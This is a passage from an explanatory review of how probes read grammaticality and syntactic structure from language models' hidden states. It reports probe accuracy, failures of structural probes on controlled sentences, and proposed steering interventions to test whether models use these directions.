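The probe's advantage over probability was greatest on single sentences, where probability is weakest. The advantage also varied by phenomenon: in Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored 78% on pairs that test islands, compared with 65% for probability, but only 74% on pairs that test ellipsis, compared with 82% for probability.

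The probe transferred from random damage to islands and agreement, so it is unlikely to have learned the individual rules from its examples. It probably didn't learn to detect oddness in general either, since it was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. Its scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with probability (0.09 to 0.47). An English-trained probe generally beat probability on single sentences in six other languages too, though probability was still better on the Dutch matched pairs in all four models tested.

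Wang and colleagues could also predict a sentence's average log-probability from the hidden states fairly well, explaining 51 to 68% of its variance. A state can therefore contain information about both grammaticality and probability, and a model's output may show less about grammaticality than its states do.

### Distances in a syntax tree

A grammaticality probe gives a verdict without showing whether the model has worked out the sentence's structure. Structural probes, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, look for that structure directly. In a dependency tree, each word is linked to the word it depends on. In "The mouse by the cat moves", "mouse" is linked to "moves" as its subject and to "cat", which modifies it. "Moves" and "cat" are therefore two links apart, although they stand next to each other. The probe learns a matrix B that makes distances between hidden states match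 distances in the tree:

|B(h_i − h_j)|² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Suppose B places "mouse" at (0, 0), "moves" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 1). The squared distance from "mouse" to each of the other words is 1, and from "moves" to "cat" it is 1 + 1 = 2, so the distances match the tree exactly. Researchers recover a tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance.

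Researchers had mostly evaluated these probes on large collections of ordinary text, where most linked words are close together. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) also tested them on 80,000 controlled sentences, using Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They varied how far apart the subject and verb were, how deeply clauses were nested, and how surprising the words were.

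The distance between linked words affected the probe's accuracy most. Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points once the two words were three positions apart. Depth in the tree also mattered, and in ordinary text the probe did no better than the model's unprocessed states on links ten levels down. Surprisal had little effect, which suggests that the probes do not simply link words that are predictable from each other.

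The probes usually failed on sentences as simple as "The mouse by the cat moves", tending to link the verb to "cat" as well as to "mouse". They made more errors when the two nouns had the same number, whereas in agreement attraction people make more errors when the nouns differ in number. An ungrammatical verb increased the probes' errors, as it does in people.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probe may fail because neighbouring words dominate its training text, because the model encodes structure in a way that no linear probe can recover, or because the model itself gets the structure wrong. The last cause is unlikely to explain most of the failures on simple sentences, because much smaller models usually choose the right verb after "The key to the cabinets" and so must have some way of finding the subject. The failures are therefore better evidence about the limits of structural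 probes than about what the models have learned about syntax.

### Directions that still need an intervention

Neither Li and Kim nor Wang and colleagues changed a model's states along the direction they found, so it is unknown whether the models use that direction when predicting words.

How well a direction separates two classes is a poor guide to how well adding it will change a model's behavior. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports an experiment on which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows, such as whether to answer in JSON (a data format) or plain text. The difference between the class averages separated the cases best, but adding it to the hidden states raised the rate of successful switches only from 13.2% to 15.6% and made the model refuse or repeat itself. Averaging four separately trained probes gave a direction that raised the rate to 53.0%.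 The mass-mean direction for grammaticality, which is also a difference between class averages, could be equally ineffective.

Interventions have worked for narrower grammatical properties. Zhou and colleagues changed a model's choice of sentence structure by editing a verb's encoded preference. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that adding directions for tense and aspect can change the tense and aspect of generated text. A comparable experiment could strengthen the grammaticality direction, remove it, and compare the results with those of random changes of the same size, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) did for the language a text is written in.

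The intervention would have to come before the pronoun, because a grammaticality judgement stored at the final full stop comes too late to influence the choice between "themselves" and "itself". If models use the direction to choose words, removing it at that earlier point should weaken their preference for "themselves".

The direction might instead help to predict the text that follows. Li and Kim suggest that errors may occur together in text, as false statements may, which would make keeping track of them useful for prediction. In that case, shifting the hidden state at the end of a correct sentence towards the ungrammatical side should make errors in the next sentence more probable. The direction would then partly encode how careful the writer is, which is related to grammaticality but distinct from it.
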